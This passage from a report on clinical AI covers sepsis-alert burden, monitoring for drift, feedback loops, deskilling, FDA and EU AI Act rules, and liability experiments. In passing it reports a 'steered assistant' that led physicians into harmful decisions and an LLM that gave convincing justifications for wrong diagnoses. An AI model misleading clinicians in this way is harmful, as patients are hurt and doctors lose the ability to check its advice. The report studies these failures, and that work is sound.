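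The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a patient who never develops sepsis can trigger alerts on several days. It also doesn't select scores based on when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues similarly estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours.

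Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. The harm may be smaller than this figure implies, since staff who received the first alert might still be watching the patient when the muted one was due. Even so, testing a model without the hospital's muting rule does not show how well the alerts will work in practice.

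### From a local test to an off switch

A hospital can introduce a tool in stages and stop if the results are poor. The first stage is local validation, in which the hospital runs the tool on its past patients' records and compares the output with what happened to them. This puts nobody at risk, but old records can make a tool look faster than it is. For example, a blood result might be listed under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later.

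Silent running avoids this problem. The tool scores current patients as their data arrive but does not show the scores to clinicians. The Boston hospitals were running Epic's second version this way when they collected their data. But silent running cannot test the display or how staff respond to it. Penda Health found during its rollout in Kenya that red alerts did not always appear on the screen, which a silent test would not have exposed. Releasing the tool to only one ward or half the staff, for example, can reveal such problems while few patients depend on it.

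After full release, a model's performance can still drift as patients or medical practice change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists ageing populations, new treatments and new ways of measuring or recording data among the causes. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model performed worse at hospitals with more cancer patients, so opening a cancer unit could also cause drift.

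*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes how hospitals can monitor a tool for drift with control charts, which plot a measure over time between limits that allow for ordinary variation. Suppose a tool flags 400 patients a month and 20% of them have sepsis. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, any month with 56 to 104 true cases counts as normal. If the share with sepsis fell to 15%, the expected number would be 60, still within the limits, and the chart would raise an alarm in only about one month in four. Tighter limits would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms for the people monitoring the tool.

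Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off, and the hospital should decide beforehand what results would justify doing so. Switching a tool off can be difficult once staff rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently at the same time, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that can't pause a tool for a test would probably also hesitate to pause it when its performance falls.

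National guidance covers much of this sequence. In September 2025, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2025) and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use. 24x7 reports that the guidance calls for policies on local validation and monitoring, and that the two organizations planned a voluntary certification programme. HAP's *5 Fast Facts* (2025) adds that hospitals should set up formal teams to govern AI. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican et al.) describes the guidance as non-binding, although some AI laws require monitoring.

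Health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without first validating them internally, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite 2025 work on US hospitals by Nong and colleagues.

### When alerts change the outcome

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that when staff act on a model's alerts, they change the outcomes against which the hospital judges the model. If a doctor responds to a correct alert by treating an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look false. This is a problem because monitoring relies on comparing predictions with what would have happened without the alerts.

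Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually identify sepsis in records by looking for organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which they infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, an alert may prompt the doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics as a precaution. The record then meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert is counted as correct because of the orders it prompted.

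In a hypothetical example, a tool flags 300 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on the alerts, 100 patients would develop sepsis, including 60 of those flagged.

| Response to alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Flagged cases | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Early treatment prevents 20 flagged cases | 80 | 40 | 50% | 13% |
| Precautionary orders add 30 flagged cases | 130 | 90 | 69% | 30% |
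| Both | 110 | 70 | 64% | 23% |

The tool is equally accurate in all four rows. In the second row it looks worse because it helped patients, so a hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a useful tool.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this problem may have inflated their results. They take some reassurance from finding that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, but prevented and added cases can cancel each other out, as they largely do in the bottom row. Their stronger argument is that the four systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so the switch probably changed doctors' behaviour less than a first introduction would have.

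A hospital can recover the missing comparison in two main ways. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes statistical models that estimate how a patient would fare under a particular treatment. These models can use ordinary hospital records, but only if the records adequately explain why doctors treated some patients and not others. The hospital could instead hide alerts for a random group of patients, much as Penda did with its silent checks. This gives a cleaner comparison but withholds warnings that might help. At Penda, these included warnings for a patient with chest pain who died. Such a test is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether the alerts help.

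### Keeping clinicians able to work without AI

Switching a tool off is safe only if clinicians can still do the work without it. The best-known evidence that they may be unable to do so comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

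The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

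The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but did not know how long doctors had spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that withdrawal time could have significantly affected detection.

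Results with AI in the same months also fit more than one explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. Randomized trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 points, so the low figure suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some trials overestimated AI's benefit because regular exposure to AI had already made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. If so, a hospital that compared its own AI and non-AI days would see a 2.9-point gain with AI but miss the earlier 6.0-point fall in detection without it.

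Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and paid less attention on days without them. That would be just as dangerous for patients seen on those days, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Later studies have not confirmed the loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

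| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the results before and after AI are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors' rate after AI was no better than before once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Trainees normally improve with practice, so AI might have slowed their learning, but the study had no group that trained without it. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

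In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients over three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. On balance, the evidence for lasting skill loss in colonoscopy is weak, and we can infer little from it about other tasks, such as recognising sepsis without an alert.

A hospital can still guard against the possibility by scheduling regular sessions without AI and tracking what its doctors find. It would need to collect results for some time before judging individual doctors. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the later three months. With that few, chance alone typically moves a doctor's detection rate by about 7 points.

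### What incident reports leave out

Hospital monitoring works best for problems that affect many patients. Incident reports can reveal rare problems, especially when hospitals share the reports. If an update stops an alert from appearing on one type of screen, each hospital may dismiss its single case as a local glitch, but someone reading reports from several hospitals could recognise the pattern. Adverse-event databases, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's database for medical devices, collect reports for this purpose.

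These databases cannot show how often AI advice is wrong, because they don't record how many times clinicians used a tool safely and many problems go unreported. Penda's staff filed only 12 safety reports in a study where physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they reviewed. Most of those errors probably did no serious harm, but the gap shows that the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors.

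Mistakes in advice are especially easy to leave out of incident reports. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but a clinician has to recognise bad advice before reporting it. Most of the physicians whom the steered assistant led into harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about it. If a patient is harmed, the chart will show the doctor's order but may not show the software's recommendation. The doctor may also be reluctant to report an error that they accepted. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, the 2025 guidance recommends voluntary reporting, which leaves the decision to report with the people involved. Hospitals could make reports more useful by saving each recommendation with the software version and the clinician's response.

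Staff reports would not capture the 1,709 Michigan hospital stays in which the model missed sepsis, because there was no alert to report. The researchers found those cases by starting with the patients who had developed sepsis and checking whether the model had flagged them.

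## Who must catch the error in law: United States and European Union rules

In the United States, most of the hospital monitoring described so far is voluntary. Federal law also exempts some decision support from device regulation, on the assumption that a clinician can review the advice. The European Union regulates most of this software as a medical device, and its AI Act will require hospitals to assign trained people to oversee it. Neither system removes the doctor's liability, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors are often less likely to be found liable if they follow the AI.

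### The US exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
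- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The exemption does not cover software that analyzes images, so none of the mammography, skin and X-ray tools in the earlier experiments qualify. It also does not cover software that advises patients directly. A program that warns of drug interactions usually qualifies if the doctor can see where its information comes from.

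The independent-review criterion matters most for wrong advice because it relies on the clinician to catch the error. FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and how its logic applies to the patient in question. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data. For the woman with pneumonia, it could flag that her kidney test is a year old.

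However, a developer can satisfy this criterion without showing that clinicians actually catch errors. FDA suggests testing the software with users only "in some cases". The doctors in the first Pakistani trial could check the advice against reference sources and still did worse when it contained errors. An LLM can also write a convincing reason for a wrong answer, as GPT-4V did in the skin experiment. A doctor who reviews that reason may not be reviewing the real basis of the advice.

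### The 2026 change on single recommendations

FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance added conditions not in the statute.

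FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The agency still considers a specific output or directive outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Such software legally remains a device, so FDA could resume enforcement without a new law from Congress.

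The guidance does not specify who decides that only one option is appropriate. In practice the developer has to judge this first, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to conclude that only one is. When a list shrinks to one item, the doctor also no longer sees that there are alternatives to consider.

FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size.

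### Urgent decisions

FDA's description of automation bias is similar to the one in this reference and includes both commission and omission errors. It reasons that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the independent-review criterion and remains a device.

The guidance describes two versions of a tool that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA intends to enforce device requirements for the version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, but not for the version that predicts the future risk of heart disease. FDA's examples of devices also include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. That description closely fits the Epic sepsis model, although the guidance names no products and is not binding.

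According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the January revision removed automation bias and urgency from the discussion of what counts as a recommendation. This changes less for urgent tools than it suggests, because FDA kept both factors in its discussion of independent review.

The evidence for using urgency as the dividing line is mixed. A countdown made pathologists rely on AI only slightly more. More importantly, the experiment with the steered assistant showed that doctors may not check even when they have time.

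### What health records must disclose

Federal rules also cover electronic health records. Since January 2025, a 2024 regulation called HTI-1 has required developers of federally certified record systems to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, training data, test results and the uses its developer warns against. For tools that a hospital buys from another company, the record system's developer only has to provide a place to enter this information.

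In December 2025, the US health department proposed repealing these requirements, so a hospital needs to check whether the repeal has taken effect before relying on them. It could instead write the same list of facts into its purchase contracts, which would also cover tools from other companies.

A 2024 federal civil rights rule requires hospitals that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination resulting from the decision support tools they use. The rule covers some biases, such as a risk score that underestimates disease in one racial group, but not ordinary errors.

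### Which medical AI the European Union regulates

The EU has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The regulation has applied since May 2021, with extra time for some older products. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous law that software using a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device. The FDA lists similar interaction alerts as examples of exempt software.

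The regulation sorts software by the harm its advice could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. In all three classes, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before sale. Manufacturers must also supply clinical evidence, reduce the risk of user error, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

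The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most AI that advises on diagnosis or treatment will qualify. The Act separately lists systems used to decide which emergency patients to treat first as high-risk.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

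Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the Act calls "automation bias."

Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself, as the prescribing experiment with medical students showed. Besides a warning, Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks and how people use it. A regulator could interpret this as requiring the system to show the date of a kidney test or clinicians to record a first judgement, though the Act doesn't prescribe either. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from their faces or other physical features, so it does not make double reading compulsory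 in medicine.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for "deployers", the organizations that use a system, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and notify the developer and the authorities.

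These duties would address several of the failures described earlier. Logs could help a hospital find bad advice that nobody reported, if they include each recommendation. A person with real authority could switch off a failing tool. But "support" would have to include time, because a radiologist with only seconds for each examination has little opportunity to form a different opinion from the AI's, even with the authority to reject it.

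Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

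The later date may also matter less than it seems, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly. Similar requirements could then apply only through the device rules.

### One antibiotic under both systems

Suppose a company sells an LLM that reads the record of the woman with pneumonia and recommends a single antibiotic to her doctor. FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The company can sell the software without FDA clearance if no other drug is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review the basis for the advice.

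Small changes would alter the result in this case. If the LLM also read the patient's chest X-ray, it would be a device that FDA intends to regulate. The same would be true if the company sold it for patients with sepsis, who may need an antibiotic within the hour. If several antibiotics were reasonable, the company could stay within the exemption by showing all of them, but FDA has not promised to tolerate software that names only one.

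In the EU, all of these versions of the software would be medical devices. The wrong antibiotic for severe pneumonia can be fatal, so the software would probably belong in class IIb or III.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter that the software names only one drug? | Yes, unless only one is appropriate | No |
| Does urgency matter? | Yes, urgent use makes it a regulated device | It may raise the risk class |
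| Who assesses it before sale? | Nobody outside the company, if it meets FDA's conditions | A notified body |
| Who must address automation bias? | The company, by showing the basis for the advice | From August 2028, the company through design and the hospital through trained overseers |

In a notified body's assessment, someone outside the company examines the evidence before the first patient is at risk. The assessment does not guarantee that doctors will catch a wrong recommendation. It also delays the software's release, which harms patients if the software would have improved their treatment.

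Both systems also depend on what the maker intends the software to do. If a doctor puts the same question to a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use, the device rules may not apply. In the EU, a hospital that sets up such a chatbot to recommend treatments can take on the developer's duties under the AI Act.

### The doctor's professional responsibility

Device rules determine what a company can sell, while licensing boards and courts decide whether a doctor acted properly. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline doctors. Its 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the doctor responsible for using AI and for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

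Under this policy, a doctor who follows the AI should be able to give a reason beyond the AI's recommendation, and one who departs from its advice should document why. Individual boards can adopt or ignore the policy. If a board applied it to the antibiotic, the doctor would need a clinical reason for prescribing the drug and could not use the FDA's decision not to regulate the software as a defence.

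This approach encourages doctors to think before they accept advice, but it may make rejecting advice more work. A doctor who agrees can often rely on the ordinary notes, while one who disagrees has to explain why. That extra work alone could make a clinician who sees dozens of alerts a day more likely to agree.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement

Bettelheim (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that AI could make doctors who disagree with it more likely to lose a malpractice case. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main study behind the article in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study's design.

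More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group was told nothing about AI. The other four were told that an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

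| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

When the AI found the lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it differently. The radiologist was clearly worse off when the AI found the bleed than when there was no AI. The radiologist may have been slightly better off when the AI also missed it, but with groups of this size the six-point difference could be due to chance.

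Siding with the patient may be fair. If a radiologist ignores a correct warning, that is some evidence of carelessness, just as it would be if a colleague had pointed out the bleed. But jurors see only the cases that ended badly. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 80 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist dismisses 81 flags, 80 of them rightly and one wrongly. A jury will hear about the one mistake, but it may never learn that most of the flags were wrong unless someone presents the AI's error rate.

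Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. A defence lawyer can present that rate only if someone has measured it, preferably at the radiologist's hospital. Local monitoring could therefore protect doctors as well as patients.

### A first reading as a defence

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected the verdict. The 282 participants considered the same brain bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist rejected the flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

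A hospital might therefore have a legal reason, as well as a possible safety reason, to ask clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's. But in the experiment, the radiologist who read first without AI also looked at the scan twice, so participants may have rewarded the extra effort rather than the unaided first reading. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

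Recording a first judgement could also hurt a doctor in court, because the record would show if the doctor had the right diagnosis and then changed it to match the AI's wrong one. A hospital needs these records to measure automation bias, but doctors may not want to create them if a patient's lawyer can obtain them.

### When the AI recommends an unusual dose

Treatment decisions, unlike a radiologist's judgment about a bleed, also raise the question of whether the doctor followed normal practice. Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI recommendations. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 with an invented case of ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected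 it. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. In the United States, lay jurors usually have to choose between experts hired by each side.

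The table groups the mean ratings by the dose the doctor gave, which isolates the effect of the AI's opinion. The paper prints one rating from the German doctors as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
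| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Every group judged the doctor more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave. The difference could be due to chance for German doctors judging the standard dose and for German adults judging the unusual one. Doctors who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice were judged least reasonable, which is unsurprising because they had departed from both normal practice and the AI's recommendation.

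The AI influenced US adults much less in the later experiment. Its agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that the pattern was the same in both years, but the size of the effect matters to a doctor deciding how much to worry. The effect may have shrunk because attitudes to AI changed or because the samples differed.

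The comparison also shows that jurors were more lenient when the doctor followed wrong AI advice and the patient came to harm (a commission error) than when the doctor rejected correct advice (under-reliance). In 2020, jurors rated both groups of doctors who followed wrong advice higher than both groups who rejected correct advice.

None of these experiments reproduces a trial, since participants did not deliberate together or hear experts argue. The German doctors worked at academic hospitals and may have less courtroom experience than the experts whom judges normally appoint. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides, but lawyers negotiate settlements with likely verdicts in mind, so the pattern could still influence doctors.

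### Why liability can encourage deference

A doctor who wants to do the best for a patient should reject advice that is more likely wrong than right, if both mistakes would be equally harmful. A doctor who also wants to avoid losing a lawsuit may use a different threshold. Suppose that patients who sue win 73% of the time when the doctor wrongly rejected the AI's advice and 50% when the doctor wrongly followed it. These figures come from the brain bleed case. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, the two legal risks are equal when

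0.73 × *p* = 0.50 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.41.

A doctor who thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right should reject its advice for the patient's sake but would be legally safer following it. The range between 41% and 50% is narrow, so on these figures the law would change few decisions. This assumes that patients are equally likely to sue after either mistake.

Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan, but they may sue over a missed cancer. When an AI flags an abnormality, the doctor therefore has a legal reason to order a scan even if the AI is very probably wrong. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he was concerned about such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. It would also weaken radiologists as a check on false alarms. In the German screening programme, for example, fear of lawsuits could lead radiologists to accept many safety-net alerts that they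 would otherwise reject.

So far this is an inference from how mock jurors reacted. No trial has shown that doctors accept more wrong advice because they fear being sued, and many doctors may not know how jurors would judge a doctor who disagreed with AI.

### Clinicians, hospitals or developers

The case for holding clinicians responsible is that they can examine the patient, ask questions and refuse the advice. The London simulation supports this for extreme doses. Responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to check the advice, but it can't help them detect errors that a single case doesn't reveal, such as a small bias in a risk score. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology.

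*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a similar complaint from Medical Protection, a British organization that defends clinicians. The organization warns that a doctor could face a negligence claim for rejecting good advice from an AI tool, or become a "liability sink" for following bad advice. The doctor may have had no say in buying the tool.

The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 that would shift some of this risk. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association wants laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

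Protecting doctors who disagree with the software would remove the legal pressure to defer to it, but complete protection would go too far. Doctors also miss correct diagnoses when they rely on software too little, as in the Korean ear study. A doctor who carelessly ignores a correct warning should not be immune just because the warning came from software. A better rule would protect a doctor who recorded a sensible clinical reason for disagreeing.

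Developers control the model, know most about its tests and can correct an error for every hospital at once. Making them pay for harm would give them a reason to look for errors before sale. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a defect, because even a very good diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong. Strict liability might lead developers to add warnings or withhold advice to protect themselves, which would worsen alert fatigue and could cause more missed treatments.

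Phillips reports that English courts have not treated software as a "product" under strict liability law, so patients generally have to prove negligence. A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, patients will not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they will still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts will give them some help with this when the technology is very complex.

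Hospitals choose the tool, supply its data, decide how much time clinicians have, and can compare results across thousands of patients. They are usually better placed than doctors or developers to find distortions and outdated records at their own sites. Holding hospitals responsible could discourage small ones from using helpful AI, since monitoring costs money. It could also discourage any hospital from looking for errors if the results might later be used against it in court.

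All three had a chance to prevent the overdose for the woman with pneumonia. The developer could have made the software reject a year-old kidney test, the hospital could have tested how the software handled old results, and the doctor could have ordered a new test before signing. If a court holds only the doctor responsible, the doctor may check the date next time, but the software will keep recommending the same dose for other patients whose kidney tests are out of date.
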